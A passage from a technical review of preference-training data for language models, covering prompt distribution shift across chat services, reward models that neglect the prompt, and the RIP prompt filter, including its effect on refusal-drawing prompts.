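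Testing the model on requests from another service, such as those in WildBench, would be more informative. If it improved almost as much there as on Arena-Hard, it would have learned something general about answering requests, but if it hardly improved, it would have learned mainly to suit one site. The second result is possible because the Arena's prompts are unusual. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. The site also attracts many developers and limits prompts to 12,000 characters.

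The researchers consider their estimate conservative because they did little to tune the models and believe that some companies could train on five to ten times as much Arena data. The estimate is plausibly conservative for Arena-Hard scores, but training on more Arena data would not show how the models perform with other users.

### WildChat split 192 ways

Prompts also vary within a single service. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested whether a model trained on some of WildChat's users can serve others. They took the first prompt and response from about 479,000 English conversations, leaving out toxic ones, and divided them in three ways:

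- By time, into 12 equal parts that they call months. They tested models on one month after training them on data from earlier months, which gave 64 settings.
- By user group, according to how early people first used the service and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data, which gave 56 settings.
- By region, using nine places such as California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, which gave 72 settings.

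In each setting, the researchers compared two models with the same base. The shifted model had trained on data from earlier months, or from a different group or region. The other model, which they call the oracle, had trained on data that included prompts from the same month, group or region as the test prompts, but not the test prompts themselves. GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

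They also measured how far the test prompts differed from the shifted model's training prompts, using 1,000 from each. For their main measure, MAUVE, a language model represents every prompt as a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorts these lists into clusters. Let $P$ be the frequencies of the clusters among the training prompts and $Q$ their frequencies among the test prompts. MAUVE compares both with the mixtures

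$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$$

as $\lambda$ moves from 0 to 1, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and summarizes the results as the area under a curve. A score near 1 means that the two sets are very similar, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap.

A second measure, the Δ-score, is a probability:

$$\Delta(P, Q) = \Pr\left[ D(X, P) \le D(Y, P) \right]$$

Here $X$ is a random training prompt, $Y$ is a random test prompt, and $D(\cdot, P)$ measures how typical a prompt is of the training set. The score is 0.5 if test prompts are as typical as training prompts, and a lower score means a larger shift. The third measure, BLEU, reflects how many short word sequences the two sets share.

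The table gives averages over the settings and the three base models. The last row shows how much two random samples of WildChat prompts differ.

| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won | Tied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
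| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

A fourth measure, perplexity, reflects how poorly a model trained on the other prompts predicts the test prompts. It barely distinguished the splits by time or user group from random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that few prompts were hard to predict.

Their abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)", meaning that the shifted model lost 73% of its comparisons with the oracle, on average across all three kinds of split. This doesn't mean that the models became 73% worse, because a loss rate counts a slightly worse response the same as a useless one.

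### Why the losses are hard to interpret

The effect of time was small. Leaving out ties, the oracle won about 54% of the comparisons, whereas two equally good models would each be expected to win 50%. The gap tended to grow with the delay between training and test. For example, one model trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7 lost 53% of its comparisons and won 30%.

This may understate how quickly prompts go out of date. The oracle's training data came from every month up to and including the test month, so for month 7 only about an eighth of it was from that month. For user groups and regions, all the oracle's data came from the group or region being tested. This difference in design partly explains the large gap between the loss rates for time and those for user groups and regions.

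It is also odd that splitting by user group produced the mildest shift by all three measures in the table, but almost twice the loss rate of splitting by time. Even between Tokyo and California, where MAUVE was 0.54, the same as the average for time splits, the shifted model lost 77% of comparisons. Larger shifts usually went with larger losses within each kind of split, but a MAUVE score alone isn't enough to predict how badly a model will do.

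Seegmiller and Preum compared each pair of user groups in both directions, and shifted models won fewer than 2% of the comparisons. If one group's data had simply made a better model, that model would have won as the oracle in one direction and as the shifted model in the other, so shifted models would have won about half the comparisons. Each model must instead have been better with its own group's prompts almost every time, even though both had the same base and learned from responses by OpenAI's models.

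Heavy users may explain part of this. The oracle never trained on the test prompts, but it could train on other prompts by the same people, and training on someone's favourite template gives it a large advantage when that template appears in the test. When the researchers read some of the prompts, they repeatedly found high-volume users submitting variations of one template, which asked for a very short reply to a message. The regional examples also seem to reflect a few people's interests more than regional habits. Two of those from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about American college sports, and two from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story.

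Language may also contribute, because one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French. But neither explanation seems enough to account for losing nearly every comparison. The researchers calculated a random baseline for their measures of shift but report none for the win rates. Training two models on separate random samples, then comparing them in the same way, would show how often one beats the other without any shift. Putting all of each person's prompts in either the training data or the test data would show how much the result depends on having the same users in both.

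### What carries over to preference training

Seegmiller and Preum used supervised training, as the Arena experiment did, so their loss rates are not estimates for training on preference pairs. They started from base models, whereas preference training usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and its penalty on moving away from the reference model limits how far the model can specialize. Lambert's view that RLHF carries over to new domains better than training on example answers also suggests smaller losses, but nobody has repeated the 192 comparisons with preference data.

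The measurements of the prompts themselves also apply to preference data, since they don't depend on how a model is trained. A developer who collects preference pairs from one group of WildChat users will face the same difference between that group's prompts and other people's. A reward model trained on those pairs could also lose accuracy on other people's prompts, but how much is unknown.

### How large the effect is

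When the test resembles the training prompts, estimates of the benefit of one prompt source over another range from a 3-point gain in win rate to winning nearly every comparison. The 3-point estimate is the only one from preference training and the only one made with the source of the responses held fixed. It is the best available guide for a developer choosing prompts for DPO, although it comes from one small model and an automatic judge.

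The larger effects all come from experiments that changed the responses along with the prompts and began with base models. Perhaps the source of the data matters less once a model has learned how to answer requests. Sun and colleagues' starting model had already learned from 100,000 examples, so its small gain is consistent with this idea. Repeating their experiment on models with different amounts of earlier training would test it.

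On tests unlike the training prompts, the advantage disappears or reverses. The model trained on LMSYS prompts scored 1.7 points lower on AlpacaEval than the one trained on synthetic prompts, and training on Arena data slightly lowered the MMLU score. These are only two tests, and MMLU is a poor measure of chat, but they give a developer reason to distrust a gain measured only on prompts from the same source as the training data. If the product's users resemble that source, the gain is real and useful to them. For a general assistant, the developer also needs a test on requests from other people, preferably more recent ones.

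## Reward models that judge the response and neglect the prompt

Training on some prompts can change a model's behaviour on others through the reward model, which may learn to give higher scores to certain kinds of response, such as direct answers, whatever the prompt.

### An invented example

Suppose labellers compare direct answers with clarifying questions, and prefer the direct answer 95% of the time on clear prompts but only 30% of the time on unclear ones. These figures are made up, and real labellers may like clarifying questions much less.

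Now take a crude reward model that can't tell a clear prompt from an unclear one. All it can do is add a fixed weight $w$ to the score of any direct answer. If a fraction $u$ of the prompts are unclear, direct answers win a share $q = 0.95 - 0.65u$ of all comparisons. Putting that share into the earlier formula $\log(q/(1-q))$ gives the weight the model learns:

$$w = \log \frac{0.95 - 0.65u}{0.05 + 0.65u}$$

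| Share of unclear prompts | Comparisons won by direct answers | Weight learned |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 5% | 92% | 2.41 |
| 40% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 69% | 50% | 0 |

The weight becomes negative only when more than about 69% of the prompts are unclear. Below that, the reward model scores direct answers higher than clarifying questions even on unclear prompts, where labellers usually prefer the question.

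If unclear prompts make up 40% of the data, filtering them out raises the weight from 0.80 to 2.94. A test of ranking accuracy would not detect the change, because the direct answer ranks first every time with either weight. The policy can still change, because under the formula for the optimal policy in the first section, training multiplies the odds of a direct answer by $\exp(w/\beta)$. If the reference model answers half of all unclear prompts directly and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy answers 69% of them directly with the lower weight and 95% with the higher one. With $\beta = 0.1$, both weights push the share above 99.9%, so at the optimum the weight's sign matters far more than its size.

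A better reward model, which can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, learns a weight of 2.94 for clear prompts and −0.85 for unclear ones. The proportion of clear to unclear prompts doesn't affect either weight, as long as the data includes enough unclear prompts. If it includes none, the loss doesn't constrain the weight for unclear prompts, and the model will probably reuse the one it learned from clear prompts.

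A reward model can go wrong on unclear prompts because its training data has too few of them, or because it pools prompts that call for different responses and averages over them. Collecting more unclear prompts fixes the first problem. If the model pools prompts, collecting more unclear ones only shifts its single weight and makes it less accurate on clear prompts. When 40% of prompts are unclear, the crude model predicts that direct answers win 69% of comparisons on clear prompts, while the true figure is 95%.

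### Separating the response from the prompt

The pairwise loss does little to make reward models use the prompt. Most pairs of responses in a dataset appear under only one prompt, so a model can often learn which response won from the responses alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025). They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and two datasets it had been trained on. For each pair of responses, they replaced the prompt with random prompts from the same dataset and recalculated the gap between the scores. The gaps still centred on their original values.

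They describe this by splitting the reward into two parts:

$$r_\phi(x, y) = r_{\text{related}}(x, y) + r_{\text{free}}(y)$$

The prompt-free reward, $r_{\text{free}}$, depends only on the response. The prompt-related reward, $r_{\text{related}}$, is the rest, and requires both the prompt and the response. Many splits satisfy this equation, so the researchers add a condition: averaged over the prompts that might have produced a given pair, the prompt-related part should favour neither response. Let $\Delta_\phi(x)$ be the reward model's gap between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ is then the number that satisfies

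$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1, y_2)} \left[ \sigma\left( \Delta_\phi(x) - \Delta_{\text{free}} \right) \right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $P(x \mid y_1, y_2)$ is the probability that prompt $x$ produced these two responses. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a program can find the solution by bisection, without training a second model.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a clear prompt and an unclear one were equally likely to have produced the same pair of responses, a direct answer and a clarifying question. The better reward model has a gap of 2.94 for the clear prompt and −0.85 for the unclear one. The equation gives a prompt-free gap of about 1.05, which leaves prompt-related gaps of about 1.90 and −1.90. For the crude reward model, the whole gap is prompt-free and the prompt-related gap is zero.

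A large prompt-free gap is not always a fault, though. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced the pair, the prompt-free gap in the equation equals the whole gap, no matter how much the model's scores depend on that prompt.

### What swapping the prompts can miss

The swap test has a similar weakness. A judge might reasonably still prefer the better written of two poems when the prompt asks for computer code and both poems are useless. The gap between two scores also hides any change that affects both equally, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. Suppose a reward model gives the poems scores of 3 and 2 under their own prompt, and −4 and −5 under the request for code. Both scores fall by 7, so the model is clearly responding to the mismatch, but the gap is 1 both times.

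They looked at the scores themselves, using prompts from HelpSteer, a set of responses rated by people, with four responses per prompt. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the reward models' scores still clustered by original prompt, which is possible because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. But the average score for each original prompt no longer tracked people's average rating. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, depending on the model, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction.

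These reward models therefore based their scores at least partly on the prompt, although some of the drop may come from the unusual input. This is compatible with Mao and colleagues' finding, because a reward model can use the prompt to detect whether a response is relevant, yet rank two relevant responses mostly by qualities that don't depend on the prompt. A direct answer and a clarifying question can both be relevant, so choosing between them is an example of the second task.

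### Training on pairs that contradict the general taste

To make reward models depend more on the prompt, Mao and colleagues changed the order in which the models learn from the data. At each step, the program calculates the prompt-free gap for a batch of pairs and splits them at a moving threshold. It trains on the pairs with small or negative gaps and returns the others to the data, where they can be reconsidered a limited number of times. When a pair has a large prompt-free gap, the model already prefers the right response regardless of the prompt, so more training on that pair could strengthen this general preference without teaching the model much about the prompt.

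The researchers first tried the new method on two altered versions of SHP, a public preference dataset, with a one-billion-parameter reward model. In one version, the longer response was the chosen one in 80% of pairs. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, so guessing would score 50%.

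The other version resembles the pooling example. The researchers copied pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the copies. To justify each swap, they added a sentence to the prompt asking for a response as short or as long as possible, whichever suited the newly chosen response. A reward model that used this sentence could learn both versions of a pair without conflict. Ordinary training instead produced a model that strongly preferred the originally rejected responses. Its accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs only and 51.6% for the new method.

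That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method gave priority to the original pairs and the model may have recovered partly by training less on the swapped ones. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model learned to follow the added sentence. The researchers' plots suggest that both kinds of pair ended up with mostly prompt-related reward gaps, but they rely on the same method of splitting the reward.

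The gains were larger with 300,000 pairs from an ordinary public collection. Average RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral 7B. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial pairs to weaken misleading cues, reached 77% and 70% respectively.

Better reward models also led to better policies. The researchers used reward models trained on SHP to pick the best and worst of a policy's own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 30.5% with the ordinary reward model, 39.5% with RRM and 40.6% with the new method. Without the correction for length, the new method's gain over the ordinary reward model was only 3.5 points, so much of its benefit seems to come from a weaker preference for long responses. Length is only one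 of the preferences a reward model can learn regardless of the prompt, and the tests do not show whether the policy became better at deciding when to ask a question.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

A reward model's output should also change little when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench in 28 ways, from paraphrases and typos to meaningless added phrases, and tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models. Accuracy fell substantially, in many cases to below chance. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always uses a heading. Swapping these formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28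 alterations.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on HelpSteer2, one in the ordinary way and the other with an added penalty for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. The table shows accuracy on the original test and average accuracy across the altered versions.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
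|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. The penalty reduced accuracy somewhat on the original test but improved results on the altered versions in every category except safety. When the researchers used each model to select a policy's responses or train on them, a judge model preferred the results from the penalized model in up to 59% of comparisons.

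Most of these alterations change the prompt and both responses together, so a fall in accuracy can't be traced to any one change. Robustness to rewording is also a poor test of whether a model uses the prompt, because a model that ignored the prompt would be robust to any change in it. The penalty concerns the wording of responses, and paraphrasing prompts instead worked less well in early experiments by Wu and colleagues. *DynaCF* (2026) similarly keeps the prompt fixed and measures how much a preference moves when the chosen response changes only in formatting, length or tone.

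### Newer reward models

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) comes closer to the invented example because it judges the same responses under different prompts. Language models wrote four responses to a task in clearly different styles, and a model then read all four and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, which suits the formal, terse response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits the casual, wordy one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

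Under this design, a judge that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so it would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best response a quarter of the time. The table compares these scores with those of some of the 24 judges in the study. The last column shows how often a judge ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt.

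| Judge | Correct in pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores the prompt (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Even the two judges with the best scores in the study chose the wrong response about half the time. They clearly use the prompt, but much less than the task requires. Size helped little, since Qwen3-235B is about thirty times as large as the Skywork model and did no better. Its rankings also changed far more with the wording.

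The fault also appears in models trained with DPO. Zhou and Li used the probabilities from the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B as scores, which were right in 55.4% of pairs, only slightly better than ignoring the prompt. A separate reward model with the same base was right in 62.7%. Choosing among other models' responses is a different task from writing one, so this result doesn't show that the DPO model ignores prompts when it writes.

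Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the data, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The prompts also indicate the desired style, which should make the responses easier to judge than responses to a request like "make this better, its for my boss". One could test such a request by keeping the same two responses, a formal email and a light correction, and checking whether the preference changes when the prompt's description of the boss does.

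Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, also treat weak use of the prompt as a current problem. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, on the theory that a response that serves the prompt's intent should contain enough information to recover it. The reconstruction errors $e_w$ and $e_l$ for the chosen and rejected responses then enter the reward model's loss:

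$$-\log \sigma\left( \Delta_\phi + k(e_w - e_l) \right)$$

If the chosen response has the smaller error, the added term is negative, and the reward model has to widen the gap between its scores for the two responses to reach the same loss. The constant $k$ sets the strength of the effect. In a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, adding the term raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

The decoder scored an original response above a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. It therefore seems to measure whether a response is on topic more than whether people prefer it. It also handles refusals poorly, because they look off-topic even when they are the right reply to a harmful request. To address this, Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response's error is much larger than the rejected one's.

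Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring might use the prompt better, since they can first state what it requires, but these studies don't settle whether they do. RMGAP's ranking judges output an order directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but asked them only for a one-digit rating. Replacing the prompt with a fixed instruction barely changed how strongly these ratings clustered by original prompt. This is little evidence that the Claude models neglect the prompt, because responses to the same prompt can get similar ratings simply by being alike.

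### Comparing two responses directly

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that people prefer one response to the other. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that such a model depends less on its training data than a reward model that scores each response separately. They point out that, even with unlimited data, the best single-number reward depends on the policy that generated the responses, because each score reflects the other responses it was compared with. An ideal preference model learns the proportion of people who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ given prompt $x$, and that proportion is the same however often the comparison appears in the data.

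One of their examples has a population whose preferences run in a circle: two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce this. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting reward model scores the responses equally. But if the policy nearly always writes B, A and C are seldom compared. The reward model then scores B about 0.69 above A and C about 0.69 above B, which implies that 80% of people prefer C to A, when only 33% do. A preference model could represent all three proportions correctly.

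The argument therefore mainly concerns the distribution of responses. This matters when developers train in several rounds, since each new policy produces different responses and, according to Munos and colleagues, the reward model has to be learned again. Generating responses from a rewritten prompt could also matter, because it changes which responses are compared with each other. The researchers acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect model, a preference model will also depend on its training data.

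That caveat applies to the pooling problem. In the invented example, the reward model's weight depends on the share of unclear prompts because the model can't distinguish them from clear ones, not because it uses a single score. A preference model with the same limitation would do no better. With 40% unclear prompts, it would put the chance that people prefer the direct answer at 69% for every prompt, clear or unclear.

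## Filters that judge a prompt by the responses it gets

Developers use reward models to choose prompts as well as responses. Most of the filters described so far check only the prompt, such as whether it repeats an earlier one or is too unclear to rate. A developer can instead have a model respond to each prompt, score the responses, and drop the prompt if they look bad. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter from Meta, called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP).

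### Two hypotheses and three measures

The first hypothesis behind RIP is that low-quality prompts, such as unclear or self-contradictory ones, tend to get low-quality responses. The second is that responses to such prompts vary more, because a model fills in what is missing differently each time.

To apply the filter, the researchers have the policy produce many responses to each prompt, 64 in the main experiments. A reward model scores them all. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, $y_w$, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, $y_l$. Each prompt $x$ then gets three numbers:

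$$m_1 = r(x, y_l), \qquad m_2 = \mathrm{length}(y_l), \qquad m_3 = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

A prompt stays if its rejected response meets a minimum reward and length, and if the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards is small enough. Yu and colleagues tried several cutoffs, and the median of each measure worked best in their main experiment. With ArmoRM as the reward model, the medians were a reward of 0.126, a length of 1,878 (apparently in characters, so about 300 words) and a gap of 0.042.

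The table applies these cutoffs to invented scores for two invented prompts: the request to improve a short email and a request to explain every line on an electricity bill.

| | Email request | Electricity bill | Cutoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward of the chosen response | 0.150 | 0.165 | – |
| Reward of the rejected response | 0.085 | 0.140 | at least 0.126 |
| Length of the rejected response | 310 | 2,400 | at least 1,878 |
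| Reward gap | 0.065 | 0.025 | at most 0.042 |
| Outcome | Dropped | Kept | |

The email request fails on all three measures. It would fail on length even if all 64 responses were excellent, because a good rewrite of a short email is also short. Yu and colleagues included length because earlier studies had found that the length of responses in the training data correlated strongly with the trained model's performance. This correlation is a reason to expect the rule to raise test scores, but it doesn't show that a prompt is bad because its responses are short.

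Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, provide some independent evidence on the two hypotheses. They had a language model grade 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts for qualities such as clarity and completeness, then sampled 16 responses to each from Llama 3 8B. The best response averaged a reward of 0.150 and the worst 0.092 for prompts with high grades, compared with 0.128 and 0.063 for prompts with low grades. Low-quality prompts therefore got worse responses, as the first hypothesis predicts. The second has weaker support, since the gap between best and worst was only slightly larger for low-quality prompts, at 0.065 compared with 0.058.

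Lee and colleagues also explain why a very bad rejected response might be of little use in DPO. The algorithm multiplies the update from each pair by $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the gap between the policy's implied scores for the two responses. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to about 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. If the rejected response is very bad, the policy soon learns to tell the two apart, so the gap grows quickly and the pair then has almost no effect on training.

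### Results on WildChat

Yu and colleagues took English opening prompts from WildChat, removed about 70,000 that came from a Midjourney template, and used 20,000 of the rest. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on all 20,000 prompts, on the 4,538 that RIP kept, and on the sets that several other filters selected.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
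|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.9% | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All | 20,000 | 48.4% | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| All, with less extreme rejected responses | 20,000 | 48.2% | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Those a model called useful | 4,299 | 45.5% | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Those a model scored highly enough | 15,963 | 47.4% | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| RIP without the reward gap | 6,762 | 57.1% | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 | 45.6 |

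RIP raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9.4 points while using less than a quarter of the prompts. Nearly all of the gain came from filtering on the reward and length of the rejected response. Adding the third measure, the reward gap, removed another 2,224 prompts and raised each score by less than a point.

RIP clearly beat the other filters only on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, its 95% confidence interval runs from 41.6 to 44.9, which includes the 42.0 achieved by filtering with a model's yes-or-no judgement of each prompt. On WildBench, the best filter that used only the prompt came within half a point of RIP.

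The third row of the table shows a test of whether the problem was the prompts or just the choice of rejected responses. The researchers kept all 20,000 prompts, but for each one they used a response a quarter of the way up the ranking as the rejected response, instead of the worst one. This did not improve results on AlpacaEval 2, but it produced about half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and almost three quarters of its gain on WildBench. Yu and colleagues conclude that bad rejected responses mainly indicate bad prompts. The WildBench result suggests that, for difficult requests, a developer could get most of the benefit without discarding any prompts.

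ArmoRM scored the training responses and helped decide when to stop training, although other models judged the final tests. When Llama 3.1 405B replaced ArmoRM as the scorer, RIP still helped, but less. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 40.1% to 44.3%, and the other two scores rose by 1.4 points each.

### Larger models, human ratings and synthetic prompts

The filter worked at least as well with a larger model. RIP kept 17,725 of 40,000 WildChat prompts for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. This raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 54.3% to 67.7%, its Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9 and its WildBench score from 55.3 to 58.8. Filtering with the 8B model's responses, which take less compute to produce, resulted in 64.5%, 76.7 and 58.6 on the same benchmarks.

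Yu and colleagues also applied RIP to HelpSteer2, whose 10,161 prompts each have two responses rated by people. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 25.2% to 34.6%, Arena-Hard from 26.8 to 35.0 and WildBench from 37.1 to 39.5. The best version of the filter was a single rule that kept the 5,081 prompts whose rejected response had a length of at least 1,303. It did not use the human ratings, and cutoffs based on them had helped less in preliminary tests. The result therefore supports keeping prompts that lead to long responses, at least for these tests, but provides little evidence about either hypothesis. The model trained on the filtered prompts also gave AlpacaEval responses that were 12% longer than those of the model trained on all the prompts, whereas in the WildChat experiment responses had become slightly shorter.

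RIP can also help to produce synthetic prompts, in a procedure the researchers call Self-RIP. They show the 8B model eight of the prompts that RIP kept, ask it to write more, and filter the new prompts too. To see which step mattered, they also tried each one separately:

| Source of the eight examples | New prompts filtered? | Number | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
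| All of WildChat | No | 20,000 | 49.1% | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| All of WildChat | Yes | 16,261 | 58.3% | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| RIP's selection | No | 20,000 | 53.6% | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| RIP's selection | Yes | 18,812 | 60.2% | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Synthetic prompts modelled on unfiltered WildChat did about as well as the WildChat prompts themselves, much as Sun and colleagues found for LMSYS prompts. Modelling them on better examples improved all three scores. Filtering the new prompts a second time is harder to justify. It removed only 6% of them, yet AlpacaEval 2 rose by 6.6 points while WildBench fell by 2.3. Removing so few prompts seems unlikely to have caused changes of that size in opposite directions, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

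### What RIP removed

To check how RIP had changed WildChat, the researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B to grade prompts by how useful they would be for training. The grading instructions favoured questions that were clear, concise and specific. A prompt counted as low-quality if both models gave it one of the two worst grades. These prompts made up 22.9% of the original set and 8.9% of RIP's selection.

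If these shares hold for all 20,000 prompts, RIP removed about 4,200 of some 4,600 low-quality prompts. It also removed about 11,300 prompts that did not count as low-quality, nearly three quarters of everything it dropped. This would be very wasteful if the only goal were to remove low-quality prompts. RIP's benefit must come partly from keeping certain kinds of good prompt over others.

Yu and colleagues examined clusters of similar prompts that the filter had removed. One contained 804 fragments of script dialogue with no request, and another contained 279 prompts that were mostly story excerpts. Few people would object to removing these. But a third cluster contained 646 prompts from a template asking for a "VERY SHORT" reply to a message, probably the one that Seegmiller and Preum noticed. These prompts are clear, and the researchers note that even the rejected replies scored above average.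 They argue that such short replies are generic and teach the model little.

That is a fair argument against keeping 646 copies of one template, though a limit on near-duplicates would also address that problem. The length rule also removes almost every request for a brief answer, so the policy is then trained only on prompts that call for several hundred words. None of the three tests focuses on whether the policy can still write one good sentence on request.

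### Prompts that draw refusals

The researchers also had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B respond to each prompt three times, and labelled a prompt unsafe if any response was a refusal for safety reasons. Filtering reduced the share of unsafe prompts from 12.27% to 0.00%. The reward cutoff alone reduced it to 0.04% and the length cutoff alone to 0.02%, because refusals are short and score low. The reward gap cutoff alone reduced it only to 8.07%.

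Sampling 64 responses makes the filter very sensitive to refusals. If a policy refuses a request 5% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. That refusal will often be the lowest-scoring response, so RIP removes the prompt. As a result, it filters out borderline requests along with dangerous ones. In one cluster of 466 prompts, most asked for comic stories about fictional characters, such as Shrek naked and farting in a bog. The researchers attribute their removal to Llama's tendency to avoid writing such stories in detail.

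These figures describe the dataset, not the trained model. Yu and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, and they note that safety criteria did not explicitly constrain the rewards. They suggest that the filter might make models safer, but it could plausibly also make them less safe.

When a policy refuses a request only sometimes, the refusal tends to be the rejected response. Training on that pair would make the policy refuse less often, which is harmful if the request is dangerous and useful if it is for a silly story about Shrek. Dropping the prompt prevents this. But the remaining pairs all reward long, compliant answers, and that habit could carry over to dangerous requests. The filter would also remove any pair in which a thoughtful refusal beat a curt one, a kind of pair that Anthropic's early data lacked.

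Testing this would require comparing the starting model with one trained on all the prompts and one trained on RIP's selection. Researchers could count how often each model refuses dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones that sound dangerous.

### Vague technical requests

Filtering by reward gap removed some vague requests. One cluster contained 140 prompts about code, some with no question and others with little more than "improve this code". Another contained 237 mostly short technical requests. RIP dropped "alignment in excel vb.net" but kept a question from someone who could not copy files to a server and quoted the error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with a large gap aren't always low-quality, but they suspect that a vague request with two very different responses is a less useful training example.

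In the second of these clusters, both responses usually scored well, and the rejected responses were on average much longer and more complex than the chosen ones. Training on these pairs might therefore have taught the policy to give short, simple answers to short technical questions, and dropping the pairs removes that training signal.

Nobody has measured how RIP affects a model's handling of vague requests in general. The researchers did not count how often their models asked a question or stated an assumption, and they tested mostly on well-formed requests. Clarifying questions may have the same effect as refusals, because they are short and a reward model could score them below a complete answer. The question would then become the rejected response, and RIP would drop the prompt.

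Keeping the prompt alone would be no better, because the policy would learn not to ask clarifying questions, as with the single-turn ratings described earlier. To teach a model when to ask, a developer would have to keep the vague prompts and change how responses are rated. Developers could also rewrite weak prompts instead of discarding them, as Lee and colleagues propose.

### A weaker result on UltraFeedback

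Lee and colleagues ran RIP on UltraFeedback prompts as a comparison for their own method, and it did worse than no filter at all.

| Test | Starting model | All prompts | RIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 7.15% | 11.90% | 8.63% |
| MT-Bench win rate | 27.8% | 39.7% | 29.7% |
| Evol-Instruct win rate | 23.4% | 33.3% | 23.9% |

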